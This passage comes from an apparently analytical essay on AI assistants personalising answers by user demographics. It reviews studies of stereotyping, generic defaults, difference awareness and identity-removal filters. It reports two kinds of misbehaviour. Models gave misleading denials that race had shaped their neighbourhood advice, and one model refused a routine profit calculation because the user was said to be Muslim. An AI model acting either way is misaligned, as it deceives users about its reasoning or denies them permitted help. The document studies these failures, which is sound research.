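A French trial comes closer to testing that. In 2009 and 2010, the state employment agency invited companies with more than fifty employees to receive anonymous résumés, and 62% agreed. According to *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, by the research network J-PAL, the agency then assigned each vacancy at random to the standard procedure or to one in which its staff removed the name, sex, age, address and marital status from each résumé. The trial counted candidates as belonging to a minority if they were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived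 in a deprived neighbourhood.

Anonymity put these candidates at a greater disadvantage. With ordinary résumés, their interview rate was 2.4 percentage points below that of other candidates, and with anonymous ones it was 13 points below. The hiring gap grew by 3.7 points. The government dropped its plans for anonymous résumés in 2015, partly because of these results.

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) offers two explanations for why anonymity hurt minority candidates, one of which is that participation was voluntary. The companies that volunteered tended to be well disposed towards minority candidates already, and hiding candidates' backgrounds stopped these companies from favouring them. A compulsory scheme would also have covered companies that discriminated against minorities, and it might have had the opposite effect.

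The other explanation matters more for assistants. Minority candidates more often had gaps in their employment history, and the companies seem to have been more forgiving of a gap when they knew the candidate's background. Phelps's formula leaves this out, because it lets a candidate's group change the starting estimate and the weight on the signal, but not what the signal means. An assistant could also misread a gap. If a refugee asks for help explaining two years without work and the assistant doesn't know the reason, it might suggest wording that suits a career break and miss the explanation an employer would find most sympathetic.

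These effects may not be the same size in advice as in hiring. An employer has a limited number of places and bears the consequences of a bad choice, so it has a reason to guess at what it cannot see. An assistant can help one user without turning another away, and it can easily ask a question. A user can also correct an assumption that shows in the assistant's answer, whereas applicants never hear the assumption that lost them an interview.

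Often an assistant's assumption about the user doesn't show, as with the narrower lists of suggestions in PRISK. Assistants probably most resemble employers who don't ask about criminal records when a good answer depends on a quantity the user hasn't supplied. An assistant asked what salary to request has to assume something about the user's experience, much as those employers assume something about an applicant's past.

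### Adding individual facts to a language model's prompt

Phelps's employers weigh the evidence correctly, but a language model might not. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 for figures involving a named person, such as an opening offer for that person's bicycle or their chances of winning an election. They ran 42 prompts 100 times with each of 40 names that Americans strongly associate with a race and sex, for a total of 168,000 responses. The prompts had three levels of detail. For the bicycle, the lowest gave only the seller's name, the middle added the make, model and year, and the highest also added a guide price of $500.

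When given only the seller's name, GPT-4 suggested much lower offers for sellers with Black names than for those with white names. Adding a guide price made the offers virtually identical, and similar figures removed most of the gaps in the other scenarios. But a middle level of detail, between a name alone and a guide price, had inconsistent effects. It narrowed the gaps for bicycles and cars but created a racial gap for houses. In some responses, GPT-4 stated its assumption that the white seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot.

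This seriously complicates the idea that more detail means less stereotyping. A guide price almost answers the question, so the name has little influence. A description of a house still needs interpreting, and GPT-4 used the seller's apparent race to interpret it. Even a figure that closes the gap may reflect past discrimination. In the prompts about salary offers, the figure was the person's previous salary, which discrimination could have lowered. Salinas and colleagues got similar results from other models of the time, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The named person was usually someone the user was dealing with, so the experiment is about third-person fairness.

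Newer models also respond unevenly to missing information. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, had 29 models choose between pairs of invented candidates for 177 occupations. Each résumé stated the candidate's sex, race and disability status. Twenty of the models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had received the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones.

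Some candidates had no work experience, so their résumés lacked the descriptions that would have shown their skills. When this information was missing, disabled candidates' odds fell from about 7% below those of other candidates to about 11% below. Women's odds also fell, but the models had favoured women, so the drop cut their advantage from about 15% to 10% and brought the sexes closer to equal treatment. The extra penalty for Black candidates was too small to distinguish from chance.

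The results for disability fit the critics' prediction that less detail widens the gap, but the results for women don't. The models also rewarded the same increase in skills more for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates than for others. Individual facts and group labels can evidently interact, and adding facts may change the size of a group difference without steadily removing it.

Evidence about users' own views is more favourable to the critics. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, politics and trust. Models were given some of a person's answers as plain statements, sometimes with demographic details, and had to predict the rest. GPT-4o was right 54.8% of the time with no information about the person,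 60.3% with demographics alone, 60.6% with 50 statements and 63.5% with 200. Adding demographics to the statements did not improve GPT-4o's accuracy by a statistically significant amount, though it did help the weaker GPT-4o mini.

Demographics were thus about as informative as 50 statements, which explains their appeal to anyone who wants to personalise answers with little effort. They were also nearly redundant once a capable model had the statements. Phelps's formula predicts this pattern, but the result depended on how Jiang and colleagues asked the question. When GPT-4o had to choose among more finely graded answers, it was 40.7% accurate with demographics alone and only 35.6% accurate with 200 statements, apparently because it couldn't make full use of what people had said about themselves.

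Current models seem better at this. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the latest version of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey. It scored 60.4% with only their demographics, hardly better than the 59.3% from always choosing the most common answer. It scored 69.4% with the interview, and 72.8% with the interview and other survey answers. The participants themselves gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time.

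Simulations based on demographics also exaggerated how closely people's attitudes followed their political ideology, and the combined information removed 60% of that exaggeration. It didn't help predict how people would divide real money in economic games, where the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the combined information. Most people would also give an assistant far less information than a two-hour interview before asking about a savings account.

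### A profile compared with a conversation

If group labels encourage stereotyping and individual detail counteracts it, a model should stereotype less after a conversation with someone than after reading that person's demographic profile. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models and 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The models answered 55 of the survey's questions on each person's behalf under three conditions: with no information about the person, with a short profile of facts such as age, education and occupation, and after a conversation in which the person sought advice about a career or an investment.

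Zhong and colleagues' main measure was the homogenization rate. They found each demographic group's median human answer to every question, then calculated the share of people for whom the model's answers were closer to those medians than their own answers were. When they replaced the model's answers with another group member's, the rate was about 50%, which they treat as the human baseline.

| Model | Profile | Conversation |
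|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0% | 19.5% |

The rate fell in every model, and in GPT-5.1, the newest of the seven, it fell by 48 points. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a compact profile prompts a model to retrieve a prototype of the group, whereas a conversation mixes the same demographic facts with the person's choice of topics and phrasing. They recommend that assistants with memory keep a history of individual interactions rather than accumulate demographic labels. If they are right, a saved note such as "retired woman, 74, Leeds" could encourage more stereotyping than the chats it came from.

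But the homogenization rate is an ambiguous measure of stereotyping. A careful guess about someone falls between the group average and what they have revealed, so it will usually be closer to the average than the truth is. In the example about financial detail, the best possible estimate would be closer to the group average than the user's true score is about 73% of the time after a passing remark and 58% after a long discussion. A model could therefore score above 50% by making sensible guesses from limited information.

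Zhong and colleagues also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to see whether the rates could have arisen by chance. In five models, the real groups produced significantly higher rates than the shuffled ones for all six demographic attributes. This shows that the models used the profiles to move towards each person's own groups. But a sensible guesser would do that too, so the test cannot distinguish reasonable from excessive use of a profile.

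Low rates are also hard to interpret, because a model that answered at random would land far from the group medians too. Zhong and colleagues think something like this explains Llama 3.1 8B's low rates. GPT-5.1's accuracy suggests that its 32.4% may also be partly noise. The conversations moved its answers away from the group medians without making them more accurate. The average correlation between its answers and people's real ones was 0.58 with no information and 0.61 with a profile, but 0.54 after a conversation about careers and 0.57 after one about investments.

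This may be due to how the team made the conversations. Another model, GPT-5, played the user, working from the demographic profile. Its remarks could sound individual but contained little real information about the values of the person whose answers GPT-5.1 had to predict. In a check on 80 real conversations between people and chatbots, three of four models gave answers further from the group averages after reading a conversation than after reading a profile. The check measured only distance from the group, so it could not show whether the answers suited the people better.

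One further test went against the idea that more information helps. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a profile and added statements of values drawn from the survey, presented as if from its memory, the homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They warn that the statements were correlated with demographics and that they tested only one model. Still, the result suggests that extra facts can reinforce a stereotype if they fit it, especially when the demographic label stays in the prompt.

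### Who has to supply the detail

Even when individual detail works as the formula predicts, some users need more of it than others. The younger user in the example received an estimate of 62.5 from one remark with a reliability of 0.25. For the older user, the same signal of 70 would need a reliability of 0.75 to produce that estimate. She has to provide much more reliable evidence to be treated equally, just as a Black applicant needed to show a clean record when a white applicant got the benefit of the doubt.

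Users also give up some privacy by sharing the extra facts, and irrelevant facts can make answers worse, as in PRISK. The case for telling the assistant more is therefore strongest for facts that bear directly on the answer, such as the price of the bicycle or the number of years before Dorothy needs her money.

An assistant can ask for such facts without asking which demographic group the user belongs to. Asking Dorothy what she has already read about investing would reveal more about her understanding of it than her age would, and she could decide whether to answer.

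## The objection that a generic answer is not neutral

An assistant that knows nothing about a user still has to make assumptions about them. If someone asks how much they can pay into a pension each year tax-free, the answer depends on the country, so an assistant that doesn't ask where they live has to pick one. Critics of withholding argue that default answers suit an assumed user, and that everyone else gets the answer meant for that person. Counterfactual fairness would still hold, because people in different groups would get the same answers, but those answers would be more useful to some groups than to others.

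*LUCid* (2026), a study of long-term personalisation, found that this assumed user usually lives in the West. When models had no information about the user and the answer depended on location, they mostly gave answers for the United States or another Western country, instead of asking or saying that the answer varied. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes work on image generation by Ghosh and Caliskan, who asked Stable Diffusion for "a person" and got pictures that most resembled light-skinned Western men.

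A default can favour the larger group even if nobody intends it to. In the earlier example about financial detail, the default of 50 was equally far from the older users' average of 40 and the younger users' average of 60 because the groups were the same size. If four in five users are younger, the population average rises to 56. That default is the assistant's most accurate single guess, but it is 4 points too low for the average younger user and 16 points too high for the average older one.

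### University and neighbourhood recommendations

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) compared models' recommendations when requests did and didn't contain signs of the user's race. They generated about 120,000 requests. In half of them, an American high-school student asked for five universities, and in the other half, a new graduate moving to New York, Los Angeles or Chicago asked for five neighbourhoods. The requests also included individual facts such as exam scores, budget and means of transport. Seven models from 2024 answered them, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

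Some requests gave no sign of the user's race. Others hinted at it, either through dialect or by mentioning something the models linked to one racial group, such as a sport, club, job or hobby. The rest stated it outright, with a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black." Kantharuban and colleagues used official statistics to calculate the percentage of people in each recommended place who were of the user's race. The table shows the average percentages for GPT-4o's neighbourhood recommendations.

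| User's race | No sign of race | Dialect | Association | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 39.2 | 38.1 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Black | 12.5 | 12.5 | 19.7 | 34.1 |
| Hispanic | 35.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 47.1 |
| Asian | 10.6 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 15.2 |

Dialect made little difference, but a hobby or job could change where a model suggested living. Stating a race usually had the largest effect. With Llama 3.1 70B, the average share of Black residents in the places it suggested rose from 7% when the request gave no sign of race to 50% when the user said they were Black.

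This tailoring was often crude. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, so it was recommending the same few places to these users. The models' explanations also differed among students who stated their race: "agricultural" was typical of those given to Black students and "stem-focused" of those given to Asian students, even though the two groups' grades and preferences followed the same pattern.

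Removing every sign of identity eliminated these racial stereotypes, as defenders of withholding would hope, but the resulting answers were closest to those the models gave White users. A White user got much the same list whether or not they mentioned race, whereas a Black student interested in historically Black colleges had to disclose more to get a list that included them. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the sanitised answers still favour one group.

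The models may have treated unidentified users as White. Alternatively, White users' statements about their race may not have affected the answers, perhaps because training discouraged the models from steering White people towards White areas. The answers for White and unidentified users would then match even if the models didn't treat unidentified users as anyone in particular. Population figures somewhat support the first explanation. White people make up roughly a third of the residents of these three cities, but between 39% and 51% of residents in the default neighbourhoods across the seven models. Some of that difference could reflect where new graduates of any race tend to live.

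The racial make-up of a neighbourhood is also a poor guide to whether someone would enjoy living there. Kantharuban and colleagues warn against guessing which recommendations users would prefer. For decades, redlining denied members of minority groups housing and services outside certain areas of American cities. An assistant that sends Black users to Black neighbourhoods without being asked could reinforce the same pattern. The experiment didn't ask users which recommendations they preferred, so although it shows that the default resembles one group's answers more than the others', it can't show how much the other groups lose.

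After each recommendation, the user asked whether their race had influenced it. Models usually answered yes to Black and Hispanic users who had stated their race. When requests only hinted at race, no model answered yes more than 7.7% of the time, and many of the denials were misleading. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered no, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were 17.8% Black on average, compared with 11.3% for requests that gave no sign of race. This is a problem for anyone who would rather tell the assistant more, because they can't rely on it to say whether a stray detail changed the advice.

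### What users want

Whether a generic answer is a loss depends partly on what people want an assistant to take into account. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people in the United States in spring 2025, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each respondent saw 20 of 60 questions that people might ask a chatbot. For each, they said whether they wanted a personalised answer and, if so, whether it should take account of their race, gender, age or other characteristics. They also rated, from 0 to 10, how worried they were about generic answers and about stereotyped ones.

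| | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about generic answers | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Worry about stereotyped answers | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Questions to tailor by race | 16.7% | 11.1% | | |
| Questions to tailor by gender | | | 23.0% | 19.9% |

Black respondents and women worried more about both stereotyped and generic answers than White respondents and men did, and they wanted somewhat more tailoring to their group. Critics of withholding can fairly say that the people it is meant to protect worry most about its side effect, generic answers. But the difference between women and men was much larger for stereotyped answers (2.0 points) than for generic ones (0.4). Even Black respondents wanted their race taken into account in only about one question in six, so withholding it would match their preference for the rest.

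Whether respondents wanted a personalised answer depended heavily on the type of question. Two-thirds wanted one about what to make for dinner, but only 21% wanted one when they asked for simple computer code. For film recommendations, 37% wanted their gender taken into account. A rule that withholds or supplies gender for every question would therefore disappoint many people.

Each respondent saw a chatbot with the face of a White woman called Kate, the face of a Black woman called Imani, or no face. Black respondents wanted more tailoring by race from Kate than from Imani, and White respondents wanted the reverse. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues suggest that people may read the face as a sign of whom the system was designed for, and want more tailoring if they think it was designed for someone else. If so, people already suspect that a chatbot's default answers are designed for a particular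 kind of user.

The paper describes the two worries as two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of their group, as when a café refuses to serve wheelchair users. Indirect discrimination means treating everyone the same in a way that serves one group worse, as when a café can be reached only by stairs. On this account, a Black user who lets an assistant use her race risks direct discrimination through stereotypes. If she withholds it, she risks indirect discrimination through answers that fit other people better. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues call this a double bind, a term they take from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji, because both choices can leave her worse off.

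The argument doesn't show that the two harms are equally serious. Some philosophers reserve the word "discrimination" for the direct kind, as the paper acknowledges. A user may also mind a dull list of restaurants less than a lower salary recommendation. How often each harm occurs is a separate question. In the same team's field study of people's own accounts, chatbots tailored their answers to race or gender very little.

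### When groups should be treated differently

For some questions, the correct answer depends on group membership. American law generally forbids employers to consider religion when they hire, but a synagogue can require its rabbi to be Jewish. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025), Google's Gemini wrongly advised that a synagogue must treat Catholic and Jewish applicants for the post equally. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang, Phan and colleagues use "difference awareness" to mean the ability to treat groups differently where the facts, the law or a stated value calls for it.

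For medicine, they cite a 2024 paper by Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson on the use of race in clinical algorithms for bowel cancer risk. Family history predicted risk less well for Black patients than for White ones, and a formula that ignored race underestimated Black patients' risk. Adding race would have put more of them in the high-risk group, who might then be offered screening. This resembles Aigner and Cain's point about exam scores that are less reliable for one group. If the same information predicts risk differently depending on race, hiding race can make the estimate worse for the group with the poorer data.

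Wang, Phan and colleagues built a test with 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. Half of the questions call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them the same. The difference-awareness score is the share of the first half that a model gets right, and random guessing would score about 33%. GPT-4o scored at least 97% on two popular fairness tests that a model can pass by treating all groups alike, but it rarely scored above 75% on this one.

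They then gave three of the larger models instructions of the kind developers use to reduce bias. In one, they told the model that it was illegal to consider any protected characteristic and that it should answer as if all of them had been removed from the question. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. It fell most on questions about values, but it also fell on factual questions. A model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would, after such an instruction, answer that neither sex was. The main exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could seek asylum.

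A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, showed the same weakness. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave it the questions about affirmative action, such as whether to make a special effort to recruit Black or White Americans into a profession. Its difference-awareness score was 76.8% at first, but averaged 24.8% when they asked each question again using three different follow-up prompts. Two of the prompts asked for an unbiased answer, and the third only repeated the question.

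Asking the model to decide first whether group membership mattered raised its score to 89.7%. But it decided that group membership mattered in 96.7% of the questions, when the correct figure was half. Its accuracy over both halves of the set fell from about 60% to 52%, so the model had mostly replaced one blanket rule with another. These questions also build in a contested value, because an answer counts as correct if it favours extra effort for groups underrepresented in well-paid jobs. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark it differently.

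The benchmark provides limited evidence about withholding because the groups appear in the question itself, as when a synagogue asks whom it can hire, and nobody proposes to delete them from the question. Telling a model to ignore a group also isn't withholding, and the model may overcorrect. The results do support the premise that equal treatment is sometimes the wrong answer. This premise also applies to users, since an American who asks whether they could be drafted needs an answer that depends on their sex, because the draft has applied only to men.

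### Why saying less pulls answers towards the centre

Anyone with unusual tastes, whatever their race or sex, can lose out when an assistant knows little about them. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) describes this in a model where people choose how much to tell an AI. Each person knows what they want from a piece of work, but explaining it takes effort. The AI weighs what the person conveys against the average preference, using Phelps's formula with the whole population in place of the group.

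Here, though, the user chooses the reliability r by deciding how much to explain. Someone who explains nothing has an r of 0 and gets the default answer, which is the population average. Explaining more raises r and brings the output closer to what the user wants. The effort required is proportional to −½ ln(1 − r), which grows without limit as r approaches 1. Nobody who uses the AI explains everything, so on average their output is nearer the population average than they wanted.

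Suppose people want answers of 300 words on average, with a standard deviation of 100. (The word counts are invented, but the penalty for effort is the one Castro and colleagues use in their illustration.) Anyone who wants between about 213 and 387 words does best to say nothing and accept 300. A person who wants 380 words therefore gets an answer 80 words too short. A person who wants 500 does best to explain enough to raise r to about 0.78. The answer then averages 457 words, with a typical error of about 60.

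The person with the more unusual taste gets a better match, but has to explain what they want. People with mildly unusual tastes end up furthest from what they wanted, because the default is just good enough for them to accept. People with very unusual tastes may do the task without the AI. If everyone uses the AI, its outputs vary less than people's preferences do, and the outputs become more alike as preferences get harder to explain.

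The model contains no demographic groups, but it implies that members of a group whose preferences are further from the population average would either accept a worse match or spend more effort explaining themselves. Kantharuban and colleagues similarly conclude that non-White users had to reveal more to get a personalised list. Castro and colleagues also consider an AI whose training data underrepresents unusual preferences. Nearly all of the resulting loss falls on people with those preferences, while people near the centre get much the same default as before.

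Castro and colleagues assume that users know what the AI's default is and can predict how badly it will fit them. A real user may not realise that a list of universities was meant for somebody else, and would then tell the AI less than the model predicts. The model also covers only matters of taste, where any output is competent but may not suit the user, so it does not apply to exam questions or medical facts.

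### Replies in defence of withholding

Defenders of withholding can reply that users can state their preferences themselves. A student who wants to attend a historically Black college can ask for one, and a graduate who wants to live near a mosque can say so. Such a request is more reliable than a guess from race or religion, since many Black students would prefer to study elsewhere and many Muslims don't mind how far they live from a mosque. In the formula, a clear request brings r close to 1, so neither the group average nor the population average has much weight.

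This reply also limits how much personalisation is lost by withholding information. If a user turns memory off, she has to explain her tastes again in every conversation, which makes her more likely to settle for the default answer. If the assistant drops only her race and age but keeps her note that she likes short answers and spicy food, she keeps most of the benefit of personalisation. Castro and colleagues recommend making preferences easier to express, for example through custom instructions that a user writes once. Their simulations suggest that this preserves the most variety when it helps the people with the most unusual preferences.

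Some evidence suggests that people struggle to write such instructions. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked all 1,200 respondents to tell a chatbot which kinds of question it should personalise. Some 22% didn't want personalised answers about work, while 9% wanted them only for work. Many other instructions were too vague to follow, such as a request for personalisation "where a unique response is required". But writing a rule for every future question is much harder than saying what you want from the one you are asking.

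A more serious difficulty is that people can't ask for something they don't know exists. A student whose family has no experience of university may never have heard of historically Black colleges. Defenders' second reply is that developers can improve a poor default without knowing anyone's group. An assistant could include a historically Black college, a women's college and a large state university in its list for every student, and explain what each offers. The student could then choose without telling the assistant her race.

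Google Translate already does something similar. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't specify the doctor's sex, so the program offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor." *LUCid* likewise recommends that models without information about the user express uncertainty or give answers that cover several possibilities. An assistant that explained how pension rules differ between countries, or asked which country the user lived in, would not need to assume the user was American.

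When an assistant has to give a single answer, a fairer default involves a trade-off. In the example with four younger users for every older one, moving the default from 56 to 50 reduces the average older user's mismatch from 16 points to 10 but raises the average younger user's from 4 to 10. Because there are more younger users, the assistant's guesses become less accurate overall. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues accept this kind of trade-off. They suggest making default content less Western and less tailored to educated people in rich countries, so that majority groups share some of the discomfort of an imperfect fit.

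Neither reply fully covers cases where an attribute changes the right answer and the user doesn't know that it does. Someone who asks which painkiller to take may not mention that she is pregnant, and a list of every possibility could make the warning she needs easy to miss. The assistant can still ask whether she is pregnant. She would then be disclosing it for a question that depends on it, which is different from the assistant already knowing it when she asks about her salary.

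## Passing on only what the question needs

The main compromise between withholding and personalisation is to show the model an attribute only when the answer depends on it. For example, an assistant that remembers a user is pregnant could use that fact when she asks about painkillers and leave it out when she asks what salary to request. Such a system needs a relevance filter, which decides for each question which facts about the user the model may see. In principle, the filter tailors answers where group membership should matter and gives people equal answers otherwise, but someone has to work out when it should matter.

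The idea comes from contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argues that whether it is proper to share information depends on the norms of the setting, which cover what people reveal there and who may learn of it afterwards. A pregnant woman routinely tells her doctor about the pregnancy, but the doctor would break the norms of medicine by telling her employer. An assistant with memory makes these norms harder to follow, because it uses the same notes about a user for medical questions, financial questions and job applications.

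Most uses of the theory in AI research concern disclosure to other people. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a test called CIMemories, which gives a model an invented user's profile and a task such as applying for a bank loan. Labels mark which facts would be inappropriate to share, such as medical history in the loan application. The theory fits demographic bias somewhat less well. If an assistant lets a woman's sex affect the salary it suggests to her, the harm comes from the changed suggestion, since nobody learns anything new about her. A filter against bias therefore has to select facts by whether the answer should depend on them, while a privacy filter selects them by who may learn them.

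### Taking identity terms out of a question

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns that second question into a procedure called Identity-Robust Generation. In the paper's example, a user who mentions being a high-school student asks which European countries use the euro.

1. A small program that recognises categories of words searches the message for terms that state an age, race, religion, gender, career or level of education. It finds "high school student".
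2. A language model judges whether removing the term would change the information needed for the answer. The list of countries is the same for everyone, so the term is irrelevant. If the student had asked which grants they could apply for, it would have to stay.
3. The model rewrites the message without the irrelevant term, which leaves a plain question about the euro.
4. A model answers the rewritten question.
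5. As an option, a model receives the finished answer along with the user's identity and adjusts only the presentation.
6. A final check compares the two versions. If the meaning has changed, the user gets the neutral one.

In the paper's example, the neutral answer gives the exact number of countries that use the euro. The student's version offers an easy way to remember the answer by saying that most Western and Central European countries use it. This is friendlier but vaguer, and whether such a change is allowed depends on what the final check accepts as the same meaning.

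Zhang and colleagues changed the question instead of retraining the model because the model apparently had the same knowledge available for every user but used it less well for some. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B the same factual questions on behalf of 18 kinds of user, its accuracy varied by up to 3.8 percentage points. But a probe, a small classifier they trained to tell true answers from false ones using the model's internal signals, was right 86–87% of the time whichever user the model had been told about. Removing the cue about the user ought therefore to be enough to recover the better answers.

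### The personalization bias score

Zhang and colleagues measured how unevenly a model serves its users with a score adapted from *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2025). Vijjini and colleagues told models that the user belonged to one of 31 groups, then tested the models' knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusal of harmful requests. One model, told that its user was Muslim, refused to calculate the profit on a renovated house, saying that buying and reselling houses was illegal.

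Zhang and colleagues use a version of the personalization bias score that averages how far each identity's score is from the mean over all identities. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly for a Christian user, 77% for a Hindu user and 74% for a Muslim user, the mean is 77%, the distances from it are 3, 0 and 3 percentage points, and the bias score is 2. If the model were equally accurate for all three, the score would be 0.

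A model that got 40% right for every group would also have a bias score of 0, and one badly served group can have little effect on the score when there are many groups. If a model scores 80% for 17 groups and 62% for the eighteenth, its bias score is only 1.9, slightly lower than in the three-group example. Vijjini and colleagues' original formula squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. It would give 4.1 for the 18 groups and 2.4 for the three, so figures from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

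### What the filter achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested their procedure, without the optional restyling, on three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used four tests. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro consists of hard exam questions with ten options. AmbigQA asks ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and Do-Not-Answer contains harmful requests that a model should refuse. The table gives the bias scores in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

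| Test | No treatment | Told to ignore identity | Irrelevant terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.78 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| AmbigQA | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 0.86 | 1.22 | 0.51 |

The reported reduction averaged 66.3%, ranging from 34% to 94% across combinations of model and test. A large reduction is unsurprising, because users from all 18 groups send the same text once the identity term is removed.

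With the filter, Llama 3.3 70B did about as well when users mentioned their group as it did when nobody mentioned an identity. It answered 80.5% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in the first case and 80.3% in the second. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 49.1% and 50.1%. It refused about 94% of the harmful requests in both cases.

The percentage reductions make the gain sound bigger than most users would find it. Llama's bias score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.89 to 0.15. On 790 questions, the number of correct answers for each identity therefore differed from the mean by about seven before the filter and about one after it. Zhang and colleagues ran each condition once, and a harmless change of wording can flip a few answers, so some of the original seven may be noise. The clear exception is gpt-oss-20B on MMLU-Pro, where the score fell from 4.48 to 0.25.

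The filter also worked on phrases from real conversations. Adding "I was born in 1985" to the TruthfulQA questions shifted Llama's accuracy by about 2.1 points, and the filter reduced the shift to 0.1. In a smaller check on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the filter reduced the bias score on TruthfulQA from 0.59 to 0.11, and accuracy stayed at 97%.

Two of the paper's authors checked 500 rewritten questions by hand, approving 98.8% and rejecting six. In some of the six, the filter removed a term that mattered. For example, it removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. In others, it kept a term that was related to the topic but irrelevant to the answer, as when a user who asked whether Americans were working longer hours mentioned working full-time.

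That success rate probably overstates how well the filter works. The team had attached identities to general-knowledge questions that had nothing to do with them, so the filter usually just had to delete an obviously irrelevant opening. The sample would have contained few cases like the pregnant woman and the painkiller, where the user's attribute changes the right answer. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave out opinions and recommendations, since identity might be needed there. Their evidence therefore doesn't cover advice about salaries, dating and where to live, although much of the dispute about withholding is over this kind of advice. Their filter also handles only identities that the user states outright, so it would leave in a name or dialect that suggests one.

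### Telling the model to ignore identity

Instead of using the filter, a developer could instruct the model not to use or assume anything about the user's identity. This worked inconsistently in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. The instruction cut the bias score sharply on MMLU-Pro, mostly because of one model, but made little difference on TruthfulQA or AmbigQA. On Do-Not-Answer, it made all three models less even-handed about whose harmful requests they refused. It occasionally matched the filter, and for "I was born in 1985" it did slightly better than the filter.

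Vijjini and colleagues had more success with Llama 3.1 8B. They tried four instructions, including one saying that the model's reasoning and safety should not depend on who the user is, and the bias score fell from 3.53 to between 1.84 and 2.09. But the instructions also often lowered the model's accuracy. They also trained a small Mistral model on preferred answers, with a random identity attached to each example, but its score fell only from 3.60 to 3.17.

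Instructions can also backfire in recommendations. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) had three small models suggest jobs or news based on the jobs a user had applied for or the news they had read. The prompts hinted at the user's gender or age with terms such as "her" or "a senior citizen". To measure unfairness, the researchers compared each list with the one the model gave for "this user" and calculated how much the similarity varied between groups.

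In the best case, an instruction to be fair reduced this variation by 74%. But when Gemma 2 recommended jobs, all three instructions tested nearly tripled the gap between "him", "her" and "them". When an instruction named gender as the bias to avoid and the prompt also said "her", the models recommended more news stories about women's sport and women's achievements. Rotar and colleagues think that naming the attribute probably made the models more sensitive to it, a risk that deleting "her" from the prompt avoids.

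Models follow this kind of instruction better when the mistake is easy to see. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to write formal messages for users whose stored preferences included jokes, emojis and nicknames. Many of the drafts used them anyway, and one message to an insurance agent began "It's Rambo here!" GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences it should have left out, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%. An instruction to use only suitable preferences lowered these rates to 22% and 13%, and both models still applied nearly as many of the suitable ones.

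A salary figure that is slightly too low is much harder to spot than a joke in a letter to an insurer. This fits the PRISK result, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stopped mentioning the user's profile but still offered a narrow range of suggestions.

### Whether style can be tailored safely

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, give reason to doubt that adapting only the style of an answer is a harmless way to keep some personalisation. They tested whether a model could learn a user's preferred style of answer from that user's earlier messages. To stop models from relying on stereotypes, they linked traits to preferences at random, so users who wrote enthusiastically might prefer persuasive answers in one run of the experiment and something different in the next.

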